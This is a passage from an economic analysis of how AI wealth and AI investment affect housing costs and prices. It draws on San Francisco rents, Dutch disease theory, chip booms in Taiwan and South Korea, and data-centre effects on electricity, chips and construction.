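Rents show more clearly what people without AI wealth face. The median asking rent in San Francisco rose 6.3% in the year to October, while rents across the country were nearly flat, according to La Vie Zine's *AI wealth is already changing San Francisco's housing market* (2026). That increase would add $126 a month to the nurse's $2,000 rent, more than the $100 the nurse saved when digital prices halved. But asking rents apply to empty flats, and tenants who stay put may pay less.

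Even well-paid people are being outbid for housing. Maxwell describes a couple with a combined income well into the mid six figures who looked at about 30 one-bedroom flats renting for under $5,000 a month and kept getting outbid. One of them moved to the Lake Tahoe area and the other pays $1,650 for a room in a shared flat. Despite their large income, they would be among the ninety in the example of the 100 households, because the outcome depends on how much the other bidders have.

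The effect has not spread evenly. Rents in San Jose, in the middle of Silicon Valley, rose 6.2%. But ABC7 San Francisco's *AI wealth ignites San Francisco home prices while Oakland stagnates* (2026) reported in August that the median one-bedroom flat in Oakland, across the bay, rented for about $2,000 a month, half the San Francisco median. This looks more like the example of the separate district than a city where the rich bid against everyone.

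In the three counties with the most AI companies, the median home buyer now pays a 25% deposit, up from 20% or 21% between 2020 and 2022. In nearby counties with fewer AI employers, the figure has stayed at 20%. On the region's median home, which costs $1.33 million, the extra five points come to more than $60,000. Deposits began to rise just before AI use became widespread in 2023, so AI wealth cannot explain the whole increase.

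#### Other explanations

San Francisco was also recovering from a slump, because many residents left during the pandemic and landlords had unusually many empty flats. According to Maxwell, vacancy rates in neighbourhoods such as the Marina and Pacific Heights have fallen from roughly 13% in 2020 to about 3%. Part of the recent rise in rents therefore only reverses an earlier fall. But the Case-Shiller index was almost flat in the year to November 2025, so house prices in the wider area picked up later than a simple recovery from the pandemic would suggest.

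Technology companies have also been ordering staff back to the office, which brings people into the city whether or not they own AI shares. That alone is unlikely to explain the jump, because Seattle also has many technology offices and its house prices fell 1.9% in the year to September, the steepest fall in the index. Mortgage rates rose, so falling interest rates cannot explain the jump either. High rates matter less to rich buyers, who often pay in cash or sell shares to raise a large deposit, as Veiga (2026) notes in *AI boom heats up Bay Area housing market*.

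The shortage of homes is harder to separate from AI wealth, because each increases the other's effect. Builders add few homes in San Francisco, and many owners do not want to sell. In La Vie Zine's *San Francisco Housing Forecast* (2026), the broker Ken DeLeon describes clients who sold a house for $9.6 million after 48 years and expected to pay about $3 million in capital gains tax. Prices grew faster in Chicago, New York and Miami, which do not have comparable numbers of AI employees, than in the San Francisco area, so scarce homes and other kinds of demand can raise prices without an AI boom.

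None of this evidence separates the effect of AI employees' shares from the effects of their salaries or of the rapid hiring that brought them to the city. The strongest sign that AI money matters is that most of the boom in prices has been on San Francisco's side of the bay, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, even though Oakland has the same climate and mortgage rates.

#### Who buys next

The equal-sharing example kept all of the new income in one place, but in practice, sharing AI wealth more widely would move most of it out of San Francisco. Anthropic's employee share pool of $232.5 billion, divided among all Americans, comes to about $700 each, which would hardly affect rents near the company's offices. So it matters a great deal for San Francisco that the gains go to a few people who live close together.

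A fairly small number of buyers can move prices because only a small part of the housing stock is for sale at any time. The property site Realtor.com expects about 34,430 existing homes to change hands in the San Francisco area in 2027, 4% fewer than in 2026. If half of Anthropic's 5,300 or so employees bought one, they would account for about 8% of sales. Realtor.com expects prices there to rise 8.6%, compared with 1.2% nationally. Its economist Jake Krimmel thinks the new wealth will reach cheaper homes indirectly, and Compass's chief economist, Mike Simonsen, expects people who cannot afford California to push up prices as far away as Texas. Both work for companies that benefit from a busy housing market. If they are right, Oakland should be one of the first places where prices pick up, but by August they had not.

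## What resource booms did to housing and local prices

A gas or oil discovery can enrich a whole country, much as a stock-market listing enriches a few thousand people in one place. Economists have studied such booms since the 1970s and call their side effects Dutch disease, after the Netherlands, where other exporters struggled once the country began selling gas from its Groningen field. Like AI, gas brings in a lot of money while employing few people. Taiwan and South Korea, which make most of the chips that AI runs on, are having an AI boom, and officials in both places have had to answer questions about house prices.

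### Corden and Neary's three sectors

Max Corden and Peter Neary published the standard explanation in 1982, in *Booming Sector and De-Industrialisation in a Small Open Economy*. Their model describes a country with a booming sector such as gas, a sector that makes other tradable goods such as machinery, and a sector that provides non-tradable services. The country is too small to affect the world prices of gas and machinery, so only the price of services depends on local supply and demand.

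In the spending effect, people spend part of the new gas income on machinery, which they can import at the world price, and part on services, which they cannot import. Services become more expensive, so service firms can pay higher wages, and workers leave the machinery factories to join them.

The resource movement effect starts when the gas companies offer higher wages and draw workers from both other sectors. Fewer people then provide services, but demand for services has not fallen, so their price rises again. The machinery makers lose workers first to the gas fields and then to the service firms. They cannot raise their prices to cover the higher wages, because foreign competitors would take their customers.

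Both effects make non-tradable goods more expensive relative to tradable ones. This can happen because the currency strengthens, which makes imports cheaper, or because local prices and wages rise while the exchange rate stays the same. Michael Reilly notes in a paper on Taiwan that Corden and Neary did not limit the idea to natural resources. Any sudden, sharp inflow of foreign currency can have these effects, including one from a manufacturing boom.

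### A gas field in numbers

To see who gains, suppose a country has 100 workers, half making goods and half providing services. Each sector's output is 10 times the square root of its number of workers, because more workers have to share the same equipment. Households spend 40% of their income on goods, 40% on services and 20% on rent for a fixed stock of flats. (Corden and Neary did not include housing.) Then a gas field starts to bring in G a year, a quarter of the country's previous income.

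Let m be the number of workers making goods, s the number providing services and p the price of services, with the price of goods fixed at 1. Both sectors must pay the same wage, which requires p = √(s/m). Households spend equal amounts on goods and services, so

p × 10√s = 10√m + G

If the field needs no workers, s is 100 − m, and the two conditions combine to give 2m + (G/10)√m = 100. Previous income was about 177, so G is about 44, and m falls from 50 to about 37. If the field earns the same income but hires 10 workers, the right-hand side becomes 90.

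| Change after the discovery | The field needs no workers | The field hires a tenth of all workers |
|---|---|---|
| Wage | +17% | +24% |
| Price of services | +32% | +33% |
| Rent for the fixed stock of flats | +48% | +43% |
| Output of other tradable goods | −14% | −19% |
| What a tenant's wage can buy | −3% | +3% |

In the first column, the country's real income rises by about 23%, but a tenant with no share in the gas can buy less than before because rent and service prices rise faster than pay does. Someone who earns the same wage but owns their flat pays no rent and can buy about 2% more of everything else.

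In the second column, gas income is the same, but tenants do better because the field competes for workers and pushes wages up. Other exporters do worse. Corden and Neary reached a similar conclusion about wages measured in services, which the spending effect lowers and the resource movement effect raises. A boom that brings in a lot of money is therefore worse for tenants if it hires few people.

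### How far AI resembles gas

AI companies come closer to the first column, since Anthropic has a very small staff for its stock-market value. In South Korea, the central bank estimated in November that employees would receive only 55 trillion won in pay, or about 10% of the 576 trillion won in extra value created by the chip boom (홍, 2026, *역대급 반도체 호황이 만든 576조원⋯기업 '쏠림'·가계 '찔끔'*).

But unlike gas, AI might help a hairdresser or an accountant work faster. If output per worker in both of the other sectors also rose by 10% in the first column, rents would rise even further, by 58%, but the tenant's wage would buy nearly 5% more than before the boom instead of 3% less. A rise of about 4% in output per worker in those sectors would be enough for the tenant to break even.

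This difference could also hurt tenants. A gas field does not replace workers in the other two sectors, but AI could. If it does, wages fall and the example becomes too optimistic. The Dutch disease literature barely covers that case, because none of the classic booms made labour unnecessary elsewhere.

### The Netherlands, Norway and Australia

The Dutch gas boom, the original case of "Dutch disease", is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, especially about housing. When The Economist coined the term in 1977, it pointed to Dutch unemployment, which had risen from 1.1% in 1970 to 5.1%. But the 1973 oil shock had raised unemployment in most rich countries. Dutch house prices climbed steeply in the late 1970s, then fell by roughly 30% between 1978 and 1982. Gas income may have helped raise prices, but although it was still growing, it could not keep them up when mortgage rates rose sharply.

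Hilde Bjørnland and Leif Anders Thorsrud (2016) studied Norway and Australia in *Boom or Gloom?*, using a statistical model of many industries at once. They found that growth in the resource sector raised productivity in other industries in both countries, an effect earlier studies had left out. Offshore drilling, for example, needs engineering that other firms can learn from. Non-tradable industries still grew faster than tradable ones, as Corden and Neary would expect.

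Higher commodity prices helped both economies when strong world demand caused them, but Australia's other tradable industries shrank when prices rose for other reasons. Norway had also put much of its oil money into a fund that invests abroad, which weakens the spending effect at home.

These results support the hope that an AI boom will make other industries more productive. They do not show whether tenants were better off, because the study was about output and productivity, not housing costs.

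### American oil and gas counties

Counties are a closer match for San Francisco than countries, because a county has no currency of its own. A boom there can only change local wages, local prices and the number of people who move in.

Hunt Allcott and Daniel Keniston's *Dutch Disease or Agglomeration?* (2018) compares American counties with different amounts of oil and gas through several decades of booms and busts. Newcomers did not fill all the new jobs, so local wages rose. But manufacturing as a whole grew during booms and shrank during busts, because many factories supplied the drillers or sold to local customers. Booms hurt only the manufacturers that did neither and had to compete in distant markets.

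In *Who Wins in an Energy Boom?* (2019), Grant Jacobsen studied wages and housing in the more recent shale boom. Pay rose in almost every major occupation, including those in which employment did not change. House values and rents also rose. Higher incomes fully offset higher rents for tenants, while owners gained from both higher pay and higher property values.

This is the best evidence against the idea that local booms always hurt tenants. But the result depends on wages rising across the board, which happened because drilling companies needed workers and other employers had to raise pay to keep theirs. It is also an average, and tenants on fixed pensions paid the higher rent without getting the raise.

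Whether AI booms work the same way depends on how many people they employ. San Francisco's AI companies employ people who spend money locally, but few people relative to the money involved. If raises for nurses and shop workers there don't cover their rent increases, the city will look more like the gas field without workers than the shale counties.

### Taiwan

Taiwan's economy grew by an estimated 7.37% in 2025, but most people there did not feel the benefits, according to Chiang's *Beyond Taiwan’s auspicious economic growth in 2025* (2026). Growth forecasts for 2026 are around 10%. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips and, according to Henry Storey's article for the Lowy Institute, about 90% of its AI servers.

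#### The dispute about the currency

In November 2025, The Economist argued that Taiwan had an unusual version of Dutch disease. In the textbook case, a boom strengthens the currency, which hurts other exporters but makes imports cheaper for everyone. The Economist said Taiwan's central bank had long prevented this by holding the Taiwan dollar down. The magazine estimated that the currency was undervalued by 55% against the US dollar, based on Big Mac prices adjusted for income per person.

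To hold its currency down, a central bank buys foreign money with newly created domestic money. Taiwan's foreign reserves grew from $90 billion in 1998 to about $600 billion, or from 32% to 72% of GDP. A central bank can absorb the new money by selling certificates of deposit to banks, which economists call sterilisation. According to The Economist, Taiwan's central bank absorbed only part of this money, and the rest lowered interest rates and raised house prices sharply.

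The Central Bank of the Republic of China (Taiwan) replied in its *Statement Regarding The Economist’s Piece “The Hidden Risks in Taiwan’s Boom”*. The bank denies holding the currency down and says the Big Mac index is a poor guide to exchange rates. It also makes three points about housing.

The central bank says it withdraws nearly all the money it creates. Between 2000 and 2025, quarterly changes in its foreign assets had almost no correlation (−0.005) with quarterly changes in the money banks hold with it. This is good evidence against the claim that its purchases of foreign currency flooded the banks with money.

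Second, it attributes Taiwan's low interest rates to low inflation and high saving, and its own figures give some support for this. Between 1996 and 2020, short-term rates averaged 2.0% in both Taiwan and advanced economies, but inflation averaged 1.0% in Taiwan and 1.7% in advanced economies. Since 2021, Taiwan's rates have averaged 1.1% and its inflation 2.2%, while rates in advanced economies have averaged 2.5% and inflation there 4.0%. After inflation, borrowing was no cheaper in Taiwan than in other advanced economies in either period.

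The bank's point about saving is less convincing as a defence, because the statistics also fit its critics' explanation. Taiwan's savings exceeded its domestic investment by NT$0.69 trillion in 2008 and by NT$4.08 trillion in 2024. In national accounts, that excess equals the current account surplus. The bank attributes it to an ageing population and low investment. Its critics would say that a cheap currency discourages imports and so helps to create the surplus.

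Third, the bank names other causes of rising house prices, including land and construction costs, companies' growing investment in Taiwan, and the government's new industrial parks and transport links, which led people to expect higher prices and to speculate. The bank thus comes close to conceding that the chip boom has raised house prices, though through a different channel.

The timing suggests that credit mattered a great deal. House prices rose faster after the second half of 2023, when the government introduced cheap loans for young buyers. The bank tightened its lending rules in 2024, and prices have risen more slowly since the last quarter of that year. Yet Taiwan's exports were 34.1% higher in the first 11 months of 2025 than a year earlier, so house prices should have risen faster if export income had been the main cause.

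#### Whether Taiwan has Dutch disease

Dino Wei, who works in the IT industry, argued in the Taipei Times that the label does not fit Taiwan. Chipmakers import much of their equipment and materials, so their sales do not push up the currency the way gas exports do. The exchange rate mostly follows foreign investors buying and selling shares. Wei blames high house prices on wages that lag behind returns on assets.

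The point about investors is fair, but the one about imports is weaker. Taiwan's trade surplus, which already subtracts the cost of imported machines, was $137.9 billion in the first 11 months of 2025. *The Ghost of Plaza* (2026), from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, summarises a lecture in which the economist Chang-Tai Hsieh put the surplus at 20% of GDP in 2025 and said it might reach 35% in 2026. Hsieh agrees with The Economist that Taiwan keeps its currency undervalued, and thinks workers have gained little from the boom.

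Storey reports that exports other than chips and AI servers have fallen by 40% since 2022. The manufacturers of these goods struggle to match the wages that technology companies pay, as the resource movement effect predicts. But they also face fierce Chinese competition, which is unrelated to the boom at home.

The spending effect looks weaker than the size of the surplus would suggest, because Taiwan invests much of the money abroad. Its life insurers hold NT$22 trillion of foreign assets, about 60% of their total assets. This is a little like Norway's fund, except that private savers carry the risk. A sharp rise in the Taiwan dollar would reduce the local-currency value of those assets, but not the amount the insurers have promised savers.

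#### Tenants and buyers in Taiwan

Most Taiwanese workers have seen little of the new income. The average monthly wage was NT$48,706 in the first quarter of 2026, only 2.69% more than a year earlier, according to The Korea Times' *Outside TSMC, ordinary Taiwanese remain detached from its bonuses, Taiwan's 10% growth* (2026). About 70% of wage earners received less than that. Makers of electronic components paid an average of NT$57,710, and hotels and restaurants paid NT$34,524. TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, set aside NT$206 billion for employee bonuses and profit sharing in 2025, 46.6% more than the year before.

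Even so, tenants may be under less pressure than people who want to buy. The central bank cites World Bank figures on what households paid for rent and utilities in 2021, with the world average at 100. Taiwan scored 71, compared with 109 in South Korea, 135 in Singapore and 177 in Japan. State-controlled electricity prices account for some of the difference, and the figures predate the AI boom. But purchase prices can be high while rents are low if buyers expect rents to grow, and that hurts people trying to buy a first home. The poorest fifth of households had an average net worth of NT$770,000 in 2021, about 20 months of today's median wage.

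### South Korea

South Korea's boom comes from memory chips, which AI servers need in large quantities. The country's two big producers, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, are sharing part of their profits with staff. Nominal GDP, which includes price changes, was 21.9% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, according to *'반도체 착시'에 갇힌 韓 경제··· 소득 폭증, 통화정책 핵심 변수로* (문, 2026). Most people are not part of the boom. *Why South Korea’s AI chip boom is a ‘serious concern’ for its economy* (Park, 2026) describes closed storefronts on many local shopping streets in June.

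#### The warning in June

Samsung and SK Hynix could provide their staff with up to 53 trillion won ($34.6 billion) by 2027, according to industry estimates in June. Lee (2026), in *Gov't wary of chip boom liquidity spilling into housing market*, breaks this down into about 23 trillion won in bonuses and more than 30 trillion won in cheap housing loans. SK Hynix pays out 10% of its operating profit as bonuses. On 27 May, Samsung agreed to pay 10.5% of its operating profit to employees in its chip unit.

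The loans may matter as much as the bonuses. Samsung lends employees up to 500 million won at 1.5% interest, so the largest loan costs the employee 7.5 million won a year. At a bank charging 4.5%, the same payment would cover the interest on only about 167 million won. A Samsung employee can therefore outbid a neighbour on the same salary, even before receiving a bonus.

Kim Yong-beom, the South Korean president's policy chief, warned that similar windfalls had repeatedly ended up in property and feared that chip wealth would be "absorbed into unearned real estate income" (Stan, 2026, *Korea’s policy chief warns chip windfall could inflate housing*). He wanted higher property taxes and said the real test would come when the chip companies paid bonuses around the turn of the year.

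#### Prices in Dongtan

House prices in Dongtan, a new town about 30 miles south of Seoul, rose before chip workers received the bonuses they expected. Company buses take workers from the town to Samsung's chip plants. Some front-line chip workers expected bonuses of at least $400,000 for 2026, according to a Chinese account of a Bloomberg report, 凤凰网's *84平公寓售价超1000万！韩国房价暴涨，中介：100%挂钩芯片* (2026). Sellers near Dongtan station raised their asking prices by hundreds of millions of won within weeks, and one flat of 84 square metres sold for more than 2.2 billion won, or about $1.4 million. Lee reports that some sellers cancelled agreed sales and paid buyers double compensation so that they could sell to someone else for more.

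| Date in 2026 | Rise in Dongtan flat prices since January | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Third week of June | 9.57% | Three weeks after Samsung's bonus deal; prices rose 2.22% in that week alone |
| Late August | More than 16% | South Korea's main share index had fallen 22% in July |
| Mid-October | Nearly 20% | The companies had not yet paid the large bonuses |

The August figure comes from 박's *반도체 효과에 뛴 동탄 집값···삼성전자 저리대출, 매수세 자극 전망* (2026), and the October figure from 이데일리's *“성과급 7억5000만원까지?”…삼전 돈잔치에 동탄 집값 들썩* (2026). As with the Californian listings, buyers acted when they learned about the money, before they received it. Prices also kept rising after chip shares fell sharply, which suggests buyers were counting on bonuses and loans more than on their shareholdings.

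The Bank of Korea, the central bank, agreed in September that the bonuses and the expected loans had made prices rise more around Dongtan. But 홍 (2026), in *경제 성장세가 집값 자극*, also reports other causes across the capital region. Buyers worried about a shortage of new homes, and an unsettled rental market pushed some tenants to buy. Prices were still rising quickly on the outskirts of Seoul, where few chip workers live, although increases had slowed a lot in the city's most expensive districts. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of Dongtan's 20% rise comes from chips alone.

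#### Where the first bonuses went

After SK Hynix paid record bonuses in February 2026, the Bank of Korea compared card spending in areas with many chip workers to spending elsewhere. Monthly spending was up to 4% higher in the chip areas, but the extra spending equalled only about 21% of the after-tax bonuses, down from 27% in 2025 (홍, 2026, *삼전닉스 성과급이 소비 살렸다…올해까지 1.7조 효과*).

SK Hynix has sites in Icheon, close to the sought-after suburbs south of Seoul, and in Cheongju, which is further away. Icheon residents bought 158 properties in Dongtan between February and July, up from 69 in the same months of 2025, according to 김 (2026), in *반도체로 번 돈, 결국 다 집으로...한국은행이 내놓은 '분석'*. Counting Suwon, Yongin and Seongnam as well, their purchases rose from 242 to 408. Cheongju residents bought hardly any more homes in the capital region than before and mostly stayed in their own part of the country. They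 also spent more of their bonuses in shops.

This shows that bonus money went into housing, but 166 extra purchases in six months are too few to explain a 20% rise in Dongtan. The count includes only buyers from Icheon, so it leaves out Samsung employees who already live in or near Dongtan, and it doesn't separate SK Hynix employees from other Icheon residents.

The rest of the spending went mostly to cars and expensive department store goods. 박 (2026) reports in *삼전·하이닉스 성과급 효과 봤더니…동탄 집 사고 테슬라 샀다* that Tesla deliveries rose by 105.6% in the chip areas and by 77.2% nationally. Corden and Neary expected boom income to raise the price of local services, but a Tesla is tradable, so buying one doesn't raise those prices. So far, the spending effect has fallen mainly on housing.

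Korea's central bank found that in earlier booms in shipbuilding, steel and cars, more of the money reached other people when the industry hired more workers instead of just paying existing ones more. This fits the difference between the two gas fields in the example.

#### Who gains and who pays

In its November study, the Bank of Korea expects companies to keep 57% of the 576 trillion won, the government to receive 31% and households 7%. The companies will probably save about four fifths of their share at first. Most of the windfall has therefore not reached potential home buyers, and what happens to it later matters more for house prices than this year's bonuses. The government's share could pay for a planned public fund of 162 trillion won.

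The Bank of Korea expects the two companies to pay about 60 trillion won in bonuses in 2027, according to 홍 (2026), in *삼전닉스 성과급 60조⋯“100만원 늘때 소비 11만원 증가”*. That is more than the whole June estimate including loans. Money Today (2026) puts the increase at about five times this year's amount. The central bank thinks employees will spend about 11% of the extra money on consumption and save most of the rest, though some could go into property. If a tenth of the 60 trillion won went into flats at the top Dongtan price, it would buy about 2,700 of them outright.

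Tenants are affected too. Many Koreans rent under a system called jeonse, in which the tenant gives the landlord a large deposit, refundable at the end of the lease, instead of monthly rent. Deposits have risen along with sale prices in Yongin and Bundang, near Dongtan. A tenant who borrows a deposit of 400 million won at 4% pays 16 million won a year in interest. If the deposit rises by 10% and the interest rate goes up to 5%, the tenant pays 22 million won a year, or 37.5% more. The Bank of Korea has been raising interest rates, partly to cool the housing market, so the boom may be raising tenants' costs through both larger deposits and higher interest rates.

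South Korea has allowed its currency to strengthen, which compensates everyone somewhat by making imports cheaper. A dollar cost more than 1,480 won at times in the first half of 2026 and about 1,350 won in September, 8% less than the first-half average. The Bank of Korea estimates that a 10% fall in the price of the dollar raises households' purchasing power by about 0.35%, which implies a gain of a little under 0.3% from this fall. A 1% rent increase would cancel that gain for a tenant who spends 30% of income on rent. Cheaper imports therefore do little to make up for expensive housing, even when the currency adjusts as textbooks predict.

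### New homes, and what happens after a boom

Building more flats can change who gains. In the earlier example of a gas field that needs no workers, the stock of flats was fixed, rent rose by 48%, and the tenant's wage bought 3% less than before the discovery. If builders add 1% more flats for every 1% rise in rent, rent rises by only about 22%, and the wage buys slightly more than before the discovery. This calculation ignores the workers and materials that builders use.

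This may be happening in Korea. A Bank of Korea official said local housing supply seemed to be one reason Cheongju's chip workers did not buy elsewhere, while Icheon's bought in the crowded suburbs around Seoul. Those suburbs may not get relief soon. In October, the bank noted that the number of new flats ready to move into was well below its long-run average. The government announced a plan in August to speed up building, but homes started now will not be ready when the companies pay their 2027 bonuses.

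Late building is a problem because resource booms end. If new flats arrive after the income has gone, tenants pay high rents during the boom and owners lose money in the bust. Rents fall in the bust, but that is little help to tenants who lose their jobs, and in the American counties manufacturing shrank along with drilling.

EconoTimes' *Rogoff Warns South Korea’s AI Boom Could Deepen Fiscal Strains* (2026) reports that the economist Kenneth Rogoff expects the AI boom to end painfully at some point and described South Korea as exposed to it. The people most at risk in Dongtan are the latest buyers. If prices merely returned to their January level, a flat bought for 2.2 billion won would lose about 370 million. A chip worker who took out a company loan to buy it would still owe the 500 million, perhaps in the same year that the bonuses stopped. Older Koreans, who own most of the housing,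 could lose all of this year's gain and be no worse off than before.

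## Data centres and the prices of electricity, chips and building work

AI companies compete with everyone else for power, chips and builders, no matter who ends up with the profits. This is the resource movement effect from the gas-field example. Goldman Sachs economists put AI investment in the United States at about $600 billion in 2026, according to Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect*. That is 2% of GDP and 10% of all American business investment.

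Most of the money goes to equipment. Kenan Institute's *Balancing Growth and Inflation in an AI-Fueled Economy* (2026) puts data-centre construction at about $50 billion a year and spending on chips, servers and fibre at $800 billion, up from less than $500 billion two years earlier. The $800 billion is larger than Goldman's total, so the two figures must count different things. If AI is making physical goods more expensive, the effect should therefore be strongest in electronics.

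Goldman's August estimate of how much other investment AI displaces is small, but it covers only the effect of AI companies' heavy borrowing. That borrowing has raised other companies' borrowing costs by 0.05 percentage points, which may have cut their investment by $10 billion. Goldman also found that companies were cutting other technology spending to pay for AI, and that data centres were drawing workers and equipment away from other building projects, but Axios gives no dollar figure for either.

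### Electricity bills

Many Americans suspect that data centres are raising their electricity bills. More than one in ten Google searches about electricity prices also mention AI, according to USAFacts' *Are AI data centers driving up your electric bill?* (2026). Studies so far have found small effects, and they differ on whether data centres raise or lower prices.

A new data centre can raise or lower other customers' electricity bills. Suppose a utility's lines and substations cost $100 million a year and its customers use a billion kilowatt-hours (kWh), so the network charge is 10 cents per kWh. If a data centre uses another 250 million kWh on the existing lines, the charge falls to 8 cents. If it also needs new lines costing $50 million a year, and all customers share that cost, the charge rises to 12 cents.

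In a wholesale electricity market, the most expensive plant needed to meet demand sets the price for every plant. A data centre whose demand brings one old gas plant back into use can raise the price of all the power sold in that market.

Watten and Bistline (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, found that doubling data-centre capacity lowered household rates by roughly 4% between 2015 and 2024, because more customers shared the fixed costs and the new demand brought in cheaper power plants. Their study comes from EPRI, a research institute that electricity companies fund. Meeks, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Growth?*, found that the arrival of data centres raised household rates by 2.1% between 2010 and 2024. The increase was smaller where the new demand made better use of the existing grid, so the two studies agree about the mechanism but not about whether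 data centres usually raise or lower rates overall.

A third estimate, from a Harvard and University of Pennsylvania working paper, is that data centres added between 2020 and 2025 raised electricity prices by $1.70 per megawatt-hour for households and $5.40 for industry (described in Nordqvist 2026, *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*). Households may also pay part of the industrial increase through the prices of manufactured goods.

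The table applies these estimates to a household that uses 600 kWh a month. The household pays about $110 a month at the preliminary national price for July 2026, which is 18.31 cents per kWh according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026).

| Estimate | What it covers | Effect on the monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| Watten and Bistline | Data-centre growth from 2019 to 2024, average of all rates (−6%) | About $7 less |
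| Harvard and Pennsylvania | Data centres added from 2020 to 2025, areas studied | About $1 more |
| Meeks and colleagues | Arrival of data centres, 2010 to 2024 | About $2 more |
| Zhou and colleagues | Texas, if developers build everything they have announced by 2030 | About $10 more |

The last row is a forecast from *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which modelled 371 announced projects in Texas that would together draw 38.9 gigawatts. In one representative case, household costs rose by 1.64 cents per kWh, with 68% of the increase coming from higher wholesale prices and the rest from transmission lines. Allowing new gas plants near the data centres cut the increase to 0.92 cents, while exempting data centres from their share of transmission charges raised it to 1.87 cents. Developers often announce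 more than they build, so $10 a month is probably too high for 2030.

Still, the forecast may be a better guide than the past, because much of the old evidence comes from years when grids had spare capacity. Latitude Media's *Studies say data centers don't raise rates* warns that backlogs for gas turbines and shortages of transformers now make it harder to add supply. Bills also respond slowly, because utilities in most states must document their costs to a public commission before raising rates (New Jersey State Policy Lab, 2026). Customers may therefore not start paying for today's new lines for a few years. The lab's own tests found "weak, mixed, and small in magnitude" evidence of local bill increases.

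The clearest exception is PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, including Virginia, the centre of the industry. Power plants there receive a "capacity" payment for promising to be available. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) found that growing demand, mostly from data centres, accounted for part of the jump in that payment between the 2024/25 and 2025/26 auctions. E3 notes that elsewhere, some of the largest rate increases came where demand had fallen and fewer customers had to pay for replacing old lines.

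Even in Virginia, a legislative review found that data centres were paying the costs they caused, according to AEI's *Data centers make easy targets for rising energy bills*. But wholesale prices can still rise for everyone when rates are fair between groups of customers. An average of a dollar or two also hides differences between households. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers* (2026) reports a study in which poorer rural households bore a disproportionate share of the cost.

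### Phones, laptops and cars

Chips have become more expensive because AI companies have increased their investment much faster than chipmakers have, as Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI and the global economy*, a July bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). The same few companies make memory for AI servers and for phones, so when they move production lines to server memory, they make less for everyone else.

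By July, American shoppers were paying more for laptops, according to the Associated Press's *Massive AI buildout poses latest inflation threat* (2026). The Kenan Institute links Apple's price rises to demand for components, and says expensive chips are adding to car prices.

Tariffs have also raised the price of imported electronics, so shop prices alone cannot show how much of the increase is due to AI. The BIS bulletin compares American export prices, which import tariffs affect only indirectly. Exports with a high AI content have become much more expensive over the past two years, while the prices of other exports fell or barely moved. This is good evidence that AI demand is raising the prices producers charge, but it does not show how much of the increase reaches laptop buyers, since many of these goods are servers and processors that households never buy.

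On a rough calculation, higher chip prices are probably only a modest burden for most people. Suppose a $600 laptop contains $60 of memory. If the price of memory doubles and the maker passes on the whole increase, the laptop costs $660. Someone who keeps it for four years pays an extra $1.25 a month. Last year's rise in San Francisco's asking rents would cost the nurse from the earlier example about a hundred times as much. Higher chip prices also make cars and appliances more expensive, but households rarely buy those either.

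### Builders, transformers and copper

Builders can earn more than twice the gross margin on data centres that they earn on other projects, according to Goldman. This will probably draw them away from other work. Construction Executive's *July Nonresidential Construction Spending Growth Entirely Due to Data Centers* (2026) reports that American spending on buildings other than homes grew 0.1% in July, and would not have grown without data centres. Spending fell in eight of 16 categories.

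This doesn't prove that data centres pushed the other projects out. The Kenan Institute's figure of $50 billion for data centres is about 4% of the $1.286 trillion spent each year on non-residential construction. Construction Executive's *What We Learned in July* (2026) reports that contractors had 8.8 months of work waiting in June, almost the same as the 8.7 months a year earlier. If data centres had overwhelmed the whole industry, that backlog should have grown more. The article does blame data centres for crowding out other commercial projects, but it also blames expensive materials and loans. The shortage is probably worse among electricians, whom data centres need in large numbers, and in the few regions where most of the building takes place.

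AI demand has clearly helped to raise the price of transformers, which change the voltage of electricity on its way to homes and factories. A utility that wants to connect a new housing estate has to order them from the same manufacturers that supply data centres.

The case that data centres are raising prices is weaker for copper. Data centres and power lines use a lot of it, but *What We Learned in July* attributes the rising cost of copper, iron and steel to tariffs. Copper trades on a world market, but a tariff can raise its price in the United States even when world demand has not changed.

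Home building has suffered during the boom, but the reason is disputed. The Minneapolis Fed points out that private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of American GDP since 2018, with AI investment rising and housing investment falling. Aldasoro and colleagues, comparing 32 economies, found that countries better prepared for AI had higher total investment, which suggests that AI was not displacing housing or public works. Both findings can be true if something else, most obviously high interest rates, was holding back American housing.

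### Land near power lines

A data centre needs a site where the grid can soon deliver a lot of power. Suppose a data centre would earn $200 million a year after all costs except land, and a company can choose between two 200-acre farm fields that differ only in when they get power. The company should be willing to pay almost $400 million more, or almost $2 million more an acre, for the field that gets power two years earlier.

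A field near a substation sells at a premium because grid connections are scarce. If a utility built another substation, most of that premium would disappear, unlike the premium on a plot next to a hospital.

There is little evidence on actual prices. The Kenan Institute says that data centres are bidding up land and construction costs but gives no figures, and it calls the link between those costs and housing inflation "muddled". It expects AI building to spread to medium-sized places with room for it, such as Des Moines in Iowa and Cape Coral–Fort Myers in Florida. That would keep data centres out of the most expensive housing markets. But people who can't afford San Francisco also move to cheaper places with room to build, so some of them could end up competing with data-centre developers for land.

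### What central bankers think

John Williams, the president of the New York Fed, has made remarks about AI and inflation that seem to conflict. On 9 July, Capurro (2026) reported that Williams said AI was now his main inflation concern. On 31 July, Williams told the Reuters reporter Derby that AI was "not a big driver of inflation right now".

The speech Williams gave between the two interviews, *Stability of Thy Times* (Williams, 2026), helps to explain how both can be true. Williams blamed inflation of about 4% on tariffs, higher energy prices caused by the conflict in the Middle East, and demand for chips, transformers and electricity from the AI build-out. Williams thought that most of the effect of tariffs had already passed and that energy prices had probably peaked. The shortages caused by AI should also ease as supply grew, but Williams called their size and duration highly uncertain.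 If AI led to a lasting excess of demand, Williams said, "monetary policy would need to respond" (quoted in Capital Brief, *AI boom adding to inflation pressure*).

The energy shock was also affecting businesses more than AI was. In the *Business Conditions Survey* (2026), which the National Association for Business Economics (NABE) published in May, more than two thirds of respondents said their materials had become more expensive over the past three months, the largest share since 2022. Nearly half said the Middle East conflict had hurt their business. According to the Associated Press (2026), 54% said rising energy prices had affected them.

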